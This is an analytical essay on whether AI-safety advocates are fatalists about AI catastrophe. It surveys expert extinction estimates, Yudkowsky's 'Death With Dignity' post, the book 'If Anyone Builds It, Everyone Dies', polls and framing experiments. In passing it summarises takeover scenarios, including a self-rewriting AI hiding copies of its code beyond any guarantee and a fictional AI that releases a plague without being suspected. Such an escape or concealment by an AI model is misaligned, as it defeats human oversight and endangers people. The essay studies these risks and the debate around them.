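| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within a decade | Caution, and action by Congress within about a year |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Within a decade | Works on alignment at Anthropic |
| Yoshua Bengio | No figure here | Perhaps only a few years to respond | No deployment of models that could evade human control |
| Nate Soares | "The most likely outcome" | None stated | An international halt |
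| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods | An international halt, backed by force |

Hinton gave his figure in a BBC interview in September 2026, as reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", so the figure is a rough guess, no firmer than the 10–20% he has given before. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI and chair of the International AI Safety Report, has called the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity". In March he told Canada's House of Commons that it was not acceptable to deploy dangerous models that could evade human control. He has also said that people had decades to respond to climate change but may not have as long with AI, which, like Hinton's warning about Congress, is a reason to hurry.

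Hubinger gave his estimate in support of a colleague who had resigned from Anthropic in protest. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him as writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The word "could" makes this a claim about what is possible, not what is certain. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* includes the qualification that "the risk from present models is low". Hubinger worries about systems that companies have yet to build, and his job is to make such systems safe.

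Other researchers gave higher figures at around the same time. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition suggests Williams thinks regulation or a slowdown could make a difference.

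Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks humanity will be "quite lucky" to find and stay on "the narrow path between all the bad outcomes", according to Common Dreams, though he gave no numerical estimate. He added that no single company or country can solve the problem. He is pessimistic about the odds but thinks cooperation would improve them. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone, and that his day job had been "to think about how to stop that".

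The table's highest estimates come from two people at MIRI. Soares describes the outcome he expects as "literally everyone on the planet dying" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Yudkowsky avoids percentages and makes the conditional claim in the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that an international limit on computing power should be backed by air strikes on data centres that break it. Whether or not this proposal is reckless, it isn't fatalistic. Among these five people, the most pessimistic also want the most drastic action.

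The critics Scripps News quotes are arguing about likelihood. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof, and thinks the warnings are not. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University doubts that an AI could easily make a virus capable of wiping out humanity, because designing one is only part of the work. If Xing is right, p0 is lower than Soares thinks.

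### One sentence for many estimates

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers, executives and other public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the signatures as a reason to take the warnings seriously, partly because many of the experts were independent of the AI industry.

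But many signatories were not independent. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. Bengio and the environmentalist Bill McKibben also signed. They could agree because the sentence contains no probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 90%, since even a 1% chance justifies a good deal of effort to prevent it.

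A fatalist couldn't sincerely sign the Statement on AI Risk, because it calls for reducing a risk that a fatalist believes can't be reduced. It also compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and governments spend money on reducing both risks because they believe it helps. Signing the statement is therefore some evidence that a person isn't a fatalist. It is poor evidence of which policies they support, because the statement doesn't specify whether mitigation means safety research, regulation or a ban, and executives who signed it went on building more powerful systems.

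### Is anyone saying it is too late?

A fatalist about AI catastrophe has to believe both that nobody can make advanced AI safe and that nobody can stop people from building it. Public figures often assert one of these, and listeners may assume they believe the other too.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, is a good example. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to summarise his arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, so the wording of the summary isn't his. It compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

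- Guaranteeing safety for good would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Nobody has ever done this.
- Mathematical proofs about software can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for a system that rewrites itself.
- Such a system could also store parts of its code elsewhere, out of reach of any guarantee.
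- With extinction, unlike ordinary computer security, there is no second chance.

If all of this is right, nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay safe. That doesn't mean it will kill everyone soon, because people live with many machines whose safety nobody can guarantee. But the risk accumulates over time. A system with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 63% chance of disaster within a century and over 99% within five centuries. So a person who accepts the argument has good reason to expect a catastrophe eventually, provided somebody builds the system and keeps it running.

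That proviso separates "uncontrollable if built" from "too late to stop". The first claim is an argument for a ban, which would be useless if the second were true. Dario Amodei comes close to the claim that it is too late to stop AI, but he rejects the claim that it would be uncontrollable.

The word "irreversible" can cause the same confusion. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks there is a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI in a "catastrophic and irreversible" way. The loss of control would be irreversible, but Christiano calls it a risk, so he presumably doesn't think it has happened.

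No one quoted in this section says that catastrophe is inevitable or that effort is pointless. This fits AISafety.info's judgement that fatalism is uncommon among people worried about AI, but it is weak evidence, because people who have given up have little reason to talk to journalists, testify to a parliament or sign a statement. Estimating how many fatalists there are would require asking people who have stayed quiet, including those who left the field.

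Teaching material for newcomers gives some evidence of which views are normal among safety researchers. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe dangers up to and including extinction. They summarise their position as "Good futures are possible, but they don't happen by default", and say that reaching them will take unprecedented coordination.

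### What divides optimists from pessimists

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort expert opinion by what people expect advanced AI to do:

- Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else cheaply.
- Under the extinction doctrine, humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence and then die out or lose its power for good.
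- Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over a large share of human work without ending or fundamentally reshaping civilisation.

Critics usually mean the second group when they talk about doomers, although David Sacks and The Dossier also used the word for forecasts of job losses, which belong to the third group. The doctrines differ over how fast AI will progress and whether people can keep control of it. Like Bensinger's bands, the classification can't distinguish campaigners from people who have given up. It also isn't neutral, because it comes from staff of the AI company Conjecture and of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. They do say, though, that many experts hedge between the doctrines.

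Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people give for their views, using the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI's risks into conclusions and premises. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. They then formed 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments from different speakers and used the models to look for where each pair conflicted.

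Of the underlying disagreements, 40% concerned causes, 26% forecasts and 11% values. Current facts made up almost 39% of the premises but only 19% of these disagreements. The optimists and pessimists on the podcast therefore mostly agreed that extinction would be terrible, and disagreed about what would lead to it.

Some of those causal disagreements are about whether action works. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and an optimist about the risk, argued on the podcast that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that AI assistants will filter out attacks by other AIs. According to Koçak and colleagues, he and Yampolskiy disagree mainly about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The pessimist has less faith in safety measures than the optimist, and in that narrow sense is closer to fatalism. But whether people could agree to stop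 is a separate question, and a pessimist who doubts that safety measures will keep up has more reason to care about it.

These percentages describe one podcast, whose host chose the guests. Language models extracted the arguments and later classified the disagreements. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests that the summaries are reliable but is weaker evidence that the classifications are.

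### What the public thinks

Of the people these figures cover, the most likely fatalists are members of the public. In September 2026 the polling company Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries about AI for Politico. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, says an average of 12% agreed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report, puts the US figure at 17%, with another 20% seeing a substantial risk and 26% a moderate one. Irtafax also describes the most pessimistic answer as "almost inevitable", an example of how easily a report can turn a probability into a claim about fate.

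People who are almost certain that a catastrophe will happen must think it is unlikely to be prevented. If "almost certain" means 95%, someone who gives a pause an even chance of happening can expect it to reduce the risk by at most 10 percentage points. But they may not have meant an exact figure, and some may have been describing what will happen if nobody acts.

In the same poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue. The published totals don't show how many of the near-certain 17% supported a pause, and it could be all of them or none. Public First could easily find out, because it knows how each person answered both questions. If many of them supported a pause, that would suggest they still think it worth trying.

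Other polls also found widespread fear alongside demands for action. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports that the pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development until a regulator is in place and to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another poll found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop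 it.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) discusses why people who have this fear carry on as normal. It cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. Using a chatbot despite fearing AI need not be a sign of resignation. One person who stops has almost no effect on the risk, so somebody can sensibly keep using it while wanting the government to step in, much as a driver can support a carbon tax.

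The pollsters behind these figures asked about danger, speed and policy, but not whether people think a pause would work or feel able to influence what happens with AI. Two more questions could cover this, one about what governments can achieve and one about what the respondent can. Someone who answered "nothing" only to the second would feel powerless without being a fatalist.

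## Whether safety advocates' own language invites the confusion

Some safety advocates do use fatalistic language. The clearest example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity obviously "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" and that survival "is unattainable". Kraus (2025) quotes both remarks in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky's later book. Anyone who read only those lines would reasonably conclude that he thought nothing could be done.

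### "Death with dignity"

Most of the post is about how to keep working despite such bad odds. Yudkowsky worried that people would lose motivation, since "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". He suggested that they stop asking whether a project makes survival likely and instead count any improvement in the log odds of survival as a gain in "dignity".

The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe. Their base-2 logarithm rises by one bit each time the odds double. If humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival, a project that doubles the odds removes only about a hundredth of a percentage point of risk, but it adds one bit. Fourteen such projects would raise the chance of survival to about 62%. Yudkowsky agrees that enough bits would mean humanity didn't die at all. But he tells people not to get their hopes up, because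 he expects a handful of projects to add a few bits, more bad news to arrive, and everyone to die.

A fatalist couldn't use this measure, because no project would earn any bits. It also requires a chance of survival above zero, since doubling zero still gives zero, so Yudkowsky's "0%" must be rounded. He and Nate Soares endorsed a clarification that the zero wasn't strictly literal and that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. Not everyone at MIRI shared his estimate. In a survey about a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who replied gave answers from 66% to 98%.

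Yudkowsky's practical advice is fairly conventional. He wants people to face the odds without pretending that a favourite plan will work, to talk openly about the danger even if some people panic, and to stay ethical, because desperate and immoral schemes won't save the world either.

The April Fools' framing made all this harder to interpret. Near the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is a joke. Yudkowsky answers "of course", then calls it a preview of what he might have to say later if things get desperate, and tells the reader to work out what is true. He wanted to leave frightened people an easy way to dismiss the post. But MIRI had not adopted the strategy announced in the title, so anyone who took it literally would wrongly think the organisation had resigned itself to human extinction. Yudkowsky did mean the pessimism, which readers who took the whole post as a joke would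 miss. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, points out that he had said nearly all of it on days other than April Fools' Day.

The reply accepts his strategy but rejects the slogan. When its author searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. In ordinary use, the phrase means accepting death and no longer fighting it. The author prefers "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game, and playing to them means playing as if one will turn up.

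Other readers were divided. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds*, a sympathetic summary, acknowledges that many people in the community thought the original post was bad. One reader said that aiming for dignity felt the same as giving up, while another said the post had finally persuaded them to try to solve alignment. The reply also mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing. That is only one anecdote, but an alignment researcher is unlikely to have mistaken Yudkowsky for a fatalist, which suggests that pessimism can discourage even people who understand it.

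The slogan also appealed to people who didn't share the pessimism. In Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speech for the darkest night of the year, the speaker calls despair a vice and thinks humanity's chances are "actually pretty good", but finds that "death with dignity" has "a way of clearing the mind".

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Over the next two years, MIRI became more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. It reported this change in its April newsletter (MIRI, 2024) and made public communication and policy its top priority. In the notation used earlier, it had lost most of its hope of lowering d, the chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence, and turned to lowering r, the chance that someone builds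 it. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares came to believe their research would be "too little, too late". They responded by trying to alert the public, but out of context the phrase sounds like surrender.

The main product of that effort was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), whose title is a conditional. Soares says on PBS's *Think with Krys Boyd* that the publisher wanted the subtitle to say that superhuman AI "will" kill us all. He and Yudkowsky fought for "would" because people can still change course, which is also why the title starts with "if". The publisher's description of the book does use "will", but adds "unless we change course".

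The title leaves out part of the condition. The book's claim covers only superintelligence built with something like current techniques and understanding. In *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz restores these conditions in square brackets and would add "probably" before "dies". According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, the authors also write that the situation "is not hopeless", because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and people can still prevent its creation. They propose a treaty to halt research that could lead to superintelligence, and MIRI includes a draft in the book's online supplement.

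The book itself contains a stronger case for the charge of fatalism. Kraus quotes its prediction that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", which, combined with the title, seems to imply that everyone will die. That doesn't follow, because the prediction presumably describes what will happen if nobody intervenes, and because the book's claim doesn't cover a superintelligence that people built long after a halt, with a much better understanding of AI. But neither reason is obvious from the title, and someone who remembers only the two statements will put them together.

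In another discouraging line from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares play down the chance that public alarm will lead to a good response, arguing that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". This is awkward in material for a book meant to alarm the public. Kraus objects that such a sweeping statement would need a book of its own.

Yudkowsky gave his most fatalistic number in conversation. Currier (2025) reproduces the opening of a New York Times profile, in which the reporter recalls Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. If Yudkowsky meant this as an overall probability, he could consistently campaign for a treaty only if he thought it would do little or had almost no chance of happening. Someone who gave this figure and believed a treaty would remove nearly all the danger would have to put the treaty's chance of happening at about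 1 in 200. Yudkowsky may instead have meant the chance if nobody acts. Only the first half of the profile's headline, "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down", would suit a fatalist.

Reviewers mostly attacked the book's confidence or its remedy. Kraus thinks the authors leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in defeating humanity, and what will happen before superintelligence arrives. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody ever suspects an AI. Kraus finds this implausible in a world that has already lived with such capable systems. He also thinks AI could help with alignment research, and that even a superhuman AI might struggle against tighter security and billions of other intelligent agents. He brings up "death with dignity" at the beginning and end of his review,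 but he complains that the authors are too sure of the danger.

The Spectator's *The end is nigh* objects that the book's plan for preventing superintelligence, which includes military strikes on countries that pursue it, could start a nuclear war. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the founders of the AI company Mechanize (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), criticizes the book's argument as unfalsifiable. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* correctly presents the thesis as a prediction about what happens if AI companies succeed. These reviewers disagree about whether the book is right, but none complains that its authors have given up. But the reviewers had read the book, and people who know only its title may react differently.

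One critic does accuse doomers of undermining themselves with talk of inevitability. Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, reconstructs their argument as follows: human-level AI is inevitable, so superintelligence is inevitable, it will kill us, and therefore governments must ban it. He then adds steps that he thinks doomers avoid:

- No ban could cover every country able to build superintelligence.
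- Nobody could verify a ban, because AI research has no equivalent of the radiation from a nuclear test.
- Only a superintelligence can compete with another superintelligence.
- "Our side" must therefore build one first, whatever harm AI companies do along the way.

He is right that people can't call something inevitable and also demand that governments prevent it, unless by "inevitable" they mean that it will happen if work continues. But he himself added the steps that lead to a race. The chip monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty is meant to answer the first two. The last step also contradicts the book. The "anyone" in its title includes our side, so by the book's reasoning a superintelligence that we built would kill us as well. Still, an accelerationist could easily use the frightening half of the argument and discard the rest, which is the danger he has in mind.

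### Doom as everyday vocabulary

Advocates also use bleak language among themselves. "Doom" is their ordinary word for catastrophe, and stating a p(doom) can signal membership in the group, whatever outcomes the number covers. *Death with Awesomeness*, a joke sequel to Yudkowsky's post, contains the line "it has never been more over". Outsiders who miss the joke might read this as a forecast.

Remarks about private life are probably more persuasive than any number. In the trailer for the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*, a speaker mentions knowing people who work on AI risk and "who don't expect their children to make it to high school". *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) quotes this line. These people are still working on the problem, but the remark doesn't mention anything that could prevent the outcome, so a listener can't tell them from parents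 who have given up.

Not saving for retirement is even weaker evidence of fatalism. One person's savings have no effect on AI, so the decision depends only on what that person expects to happen. Some people joke that "the singularity is my retirement plan", where the singularity is the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich has as little reason to save as someone who expects AI to kill them before they retire.

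The anthropologist Spencer Kaplan, who did his research in the San Francisco Bay Area, never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer, though people may use the word more freely on podcasts and forums than with a visiting researcher. Some come close to adopting the label. Liron Shapira calls his podcast *Doom Debates*, and *Open letter to doomers* urges "all sorts of doomers" to build a better culture "between us" and "solve this problem as fast as we can". In the letter, a doomer is someone trying to prevent the catastrophe. People who adopt the label can't reasonably object when others use it too, but they can object when others take it to mean a person who has given up.

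### Which phrases claim that doom is inevitable?

A fair test is what someone who understood the exact words correctly would conclude from them alone. A phrase asserts inevitability if it means that no possible action would help. It suggests inevitability if it fits both fatalism and a call for action. People misread a phrase if they can find fatalism in it only by ignoring some of its words.

| Phrase | Judgement | Reason |
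|---|---|---|
| Survival "is unattainable" | Asserts it | No condition or exception, though the rest of the post contradicts a literal reading |
| Chances going "from 0% to 0%" | Asserts it, if literal | Nothing can improve a chance that stays at zero |
| "Death with dignity" | Strongly suggests it | The usual meaning is acceptance of death, while Yudkowsky's definition requires effort |
| A 99.5% chance that AI will kill you | Suggests it | Leaves little room for action, and no condition stated |
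| Children who won't reach high school | Suggests it | A forecast with no mention of what could change it |
| Superintelligence "will predictably be developed" | Suggests it | Sounds like development inevitability, in a book about how to prevent development |
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | Misread | The first word is "if" |
| "Why superhuman AI would kill us all" | Misread | "Would" depends on someone building it |
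| A stated p(doom) | Misread | Any figure below 100% leaves a chance of survival |

The phrases in the first two rows come from one man's post, and his later book for the general public is much more careful. Advocates are responsible for the confusion when they call disaster inevitable without meaning it. They share responsibility for confusion over the phrases in the middle of the table, which they could usually prevent by adding a few words about what would help. Critics who treat the book's title as fatalism are solely responsible for that misreading.

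### The case for speaking bluntly

Advocates choose alarming words because people ignore mild ones. Soares told PBS that many people in the field are trying to sound the alarm, but nobody wants to sound too alarmist. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that at some point "restraint means no one hears what you are saying". He criticises Dario Amodei for speaking of "autonomy" when he could have said "AI takeover" or "everyone dies", because the milder word makes the warning easy to ignore for people who would rather not listen.

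MIRI's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* rejects the advice that advocates should hide their fear of extinction and talk instead about job losses, bioterrorism or the water that data centres use. MIRI calls this "too clever by half" and considers it dishonest. It thinks people are good at spotting such tactics and says it has already seen the approach backfire. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI also argued that candour helps to bring unfamiliar ideas into the range of respectable opinion.

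Alexander explains in his *Book Review* that moderates think a cautious tone keeps academics, companies and governments willing to talk, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a clear one. He notes that each side honestly holds its position and also happens to believe its own message is better public relations. That coincidence is a good reason to distrust both sides' claims about public relations, at least until someone measures the effects.

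The argument for bluntness doesn't justify sounding fatalistic. "Would kill us all" is as frightening as "will kill us all" and more accurate. An advocate who thinks a treaty could save everyone but mentions only the deaths is not being fully candid either.

### What caused the political backlash?

Amodei blames the backlash on sensational warnings about AI in 2023 and 2024, which he thinks made AI risk a partisan issue and led to gridlock. He says that by 2025 and 2026, many political decisions were about AI's opportunities rather than its risks.

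Mowshowitz calls this account false. He attributes the backlash mainly to a coordinated effort by "power and economic interests", whose language was more sensational than anything safety advocates had said. He also blames the passage of time, because when a predicted danger doesn't arrive promptly, people act as if the warning was exaggerated, as they have with nuclear war. He admits that advocates made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and several proposed laws that set their computing-power thresholds too low. But he says that every political movement overreaches somewhere, and that most advocates have shown extraordinary restraint.

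The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* supports the point about time, an explanation that doesn't depend on either side being at fault. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, but the public then moved on and began using AI for work, for school and to plan children's birthday parties.

The timing of events won't settle the dispute. Marc Andreessen published his attack on doomers in June 2023, during the period in which Amodei says the worst voices were rising, so the alarm and the organised opposition to it grew up together. The explanations do make different predictions about other things:

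- If off-putting language was the main cause, the lawmakers who heard the most of it should have lost interest fastest, and sober proposals should have done better than dramatic ones.
- If economic interests were the main cause, support should have fallen most among lawmakers whom the industry lobbied or funded. Proposals that cost the industry money should have failed however politely anyone argued for them.
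- If the passage of time was the main cause, concern should have faded even among people who had heard neither side, and returned after a serious incident.

Nobody appears to have run these comparisons, but Amodei supplies some evidence against his own view. Anthropic has argued for chip export controls and modest regulation in the measured style he recommends, and he says US policymakers have largely rejected even those. At the end of the essay, he says even the simplest measures struggle because there are "literally trillions of dollars per year" to be made from AI, which is close to Mowshowitz's view. He also says in a footnote that the public, unlike policymakers, is very concerned about AI risks. If strange language had turned people against the subject, it would probably have put off the public too, whereas lobbyists concentrate on policymakers.

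This evidence favours economic interests as the explanation but doesn't rule out a role for language. Policymakers may have heard more from activists than the public did, and opponents of regulation could have used the most embarrassing quotations to discredit sober proposals too. Mowshowitz asserts that the opposition was coordinated but doesn't show how much it changed anyone's vote. Researchers could interview legislative staff about why their employers changed position and compare the answers with lobbying records from before and after the change. They could also compare countries, since the same English-language posts reached places with a large AI industry and places with almost none.

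### Apocalyptic language and violence

Abrams raised a more serious concern in July 2026, arguing that apocalyptic talk about AI may be contributing to political violence. She says people who think the end is near become more willing to take risks and support extreme action, and some come to feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply.

Her main example is from April 2026, when a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had earlier told podcast reporters that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Abrams says he had a manifesto listing AI executives to kill. She also discusses the Zizians, a cult-like group she connects with six deaths. Its leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. She compares these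 cases with the Islamic State and with white supremacists who try to hasten society's collapse.

She aims much of her criticism at the industry. She quotes warnings from Altman and Elon Musk, and says such language from executives understandably frightens ordinary people. She accepts that companies must be open about the risks, but wants them to rely on facts rather than fear.

These cases show that people with apocalyptic beliefs sometimes commit violence, but not how often, or whether the rhetoric caused it. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. Almost none of those tens of millions of adults attack anyone, so an apocalyptic belief on its own predicts very little about violence. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whom she also discusses, bombed people for nearly 20 years out of hatred for industrial society, long before the current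 argument about AI. Her advice is also hard to follow for people who sincerely think extinction is likely, because they believe the frightening statement is factual.

An attack meant to stop AI isn't fatalistic, because the attacker must believe it would change the outcome. The Islamic State and the white supremacists differ from such attackers because, according to Abrams, they use or welcome the prospect of collapse and aren't trying to prevent it.

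Hopelessness might even restrain people. In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky argues that he is relatively safe to be around because he doesn't believe any extreme and unethical act would work, and he won't abandon his ethics only to fail anyway. Some readers feared that "play to your outs" would have the opposite effect, and that people who believed they had found the only remaining way to win would do something crazy, since it is much easier to devise a plan that causes great damage than one that solves the problem. The more hopeful slogan may therefore be better for morale but more likely to lead a few people to do something dangerous. Telling people that action can still help doesn't remove this danger, so advocates also have to be clear about which actions they mean.

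## Experiments on alarming messages, fatalism and labels

In the experiments so far, people who read or hear a frightening warning about AI become more worried but show little sign of giving up. However, no experiment appears to have tested whether such warnings make people feel helpless or think an AI catastrophe is inevitable. The best evidence on fatalism comes from climate research.

A warning can fail because listeners don't believe it, or because they believe it so completely that they think no effort would help. Neither group will sign a petition, so a researcher who only counts signatures can't tell them apart. It helps to also measure efficacy belief, which is the belief that a proposed action such as regulation would work.

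### Fear, hope and regulation

One AI experiment did measure efficacy belief. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna, who posted her results on the Effective Altruism Forum, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One discussed only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

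Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The frightening article raised the ratings most and the hopeful one least. Among readers of the frightening article, 9% chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the hopeful article may have had no advantage. An automatic summary on the forum leaves out this qualification and attributes "greater support for AI regulation" to the hopeful appeal.

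Participants who felt more fear supported regulation more, but readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and had more confidence that regulation would work. Johanna thinks this at least partly explains their high support. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the articles' effects, because she randomised what people read, not what they believed about regulation. Some people may have called regulation effective because they already liked it. The difference in confidence also doesn't show that the frightening article made people despair of regulation, since that article could have left their confidence unchanged.

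The results on support for a six-month pause in some AI development are harder to reconcile with despair, because people who had given up would have little reason to want a pause. The frightening article raised support the most. Participants who felt more fear tended to support a pause more, while those who felt more hope tended to support it less. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for information about AI risks or start a conversation about them.

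Johanna warns that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had trouble choosing her statistical methods. She also used only one article for each tone, and a reader of her post pointed out that the differences could therefore come from something in the articles other than tone. An average can also rise even if a few people give up.

"Hope" can mean two different things in these studies. Johanna's hopeful article was about reducing the danger. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested hope about the technology itself in a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment made people more optimistic, but also reduced their support for regulation and increased their support for subsidies. In the notation used earlier, a message that AI is good for us lowers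 p0, the chance of catastrophe without an effort to prevent it, while a message that people can make AI safe lowers p1, the chance with that effort. Advocates who want to avoid sounding fatalistic need the message that people can make AI safe, since the other could persuade people that there is nothing to prevent.

### Audiences that became more pessimistic

Several researchers have asked people about AI before and after showing them a warning. Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, then read a news article or watched a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and answered again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Georgiadis also asked them to list the most likely causes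 of extinction. On average, 40% of participants moved AI up their list or added it, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of this came from the warnings. Georgiadis counted any rise as an effect and treated a fall as no effect, so random changes in people's answers between the two surveys could count as successes. Participants who had become more aware of the risk widely endorsed a government role in regulating AI, which doesn't suggest despair. In the comments, one reader objects to measuring success by how many people have "a new nightmare to stress them out". Another comment proposes asking whether society should fund research to make AI safer, which would reveal more about fatalism than asking for a probability.

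In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a Harvard audience a much more pessimistic message. He summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, spent another 35 answering counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceeded "largely unimpeded". Their answers are therefore estimates of p0, which few surveys specify so clearly.

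The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Over the same hour, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. So the audience became both more pessimistic and more committed to prevention, whereas fatalism would have reduced their commitment. Newcomers changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

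These 89 people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they made up only half the audience. The study had no control group, and some participants may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who was also an author of the study. Agreement that the risk should be a priority was already 93% before the talk, so it had little room to rise.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson also reports a pilot study with 100 participants, in which short explanations influenced people's concern about AI and their support for regulation. Like Georgiadis and Soares, Wilson wants to spread these warnings, so it would be useful for someone without that aim to repeat the studies.

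The Harvard survey would have tested for fatalism if it had also asked, "How likely would this be if governments signed a treaty to prevent it?" Suppose the average answers to the two questions were 20% and 12% before a talk, and 40% and 25% afterwards. The audience has become more pessimistic, but it now expects the treaty to reduce the risk by 15 percentage points instead of 8, so it has more reason to act. If the answers afterwards were both 40%, the talk would have persuaded people that the treaty was useless. A survey with only the first question would record a rise from 20% to 40% in both cases.

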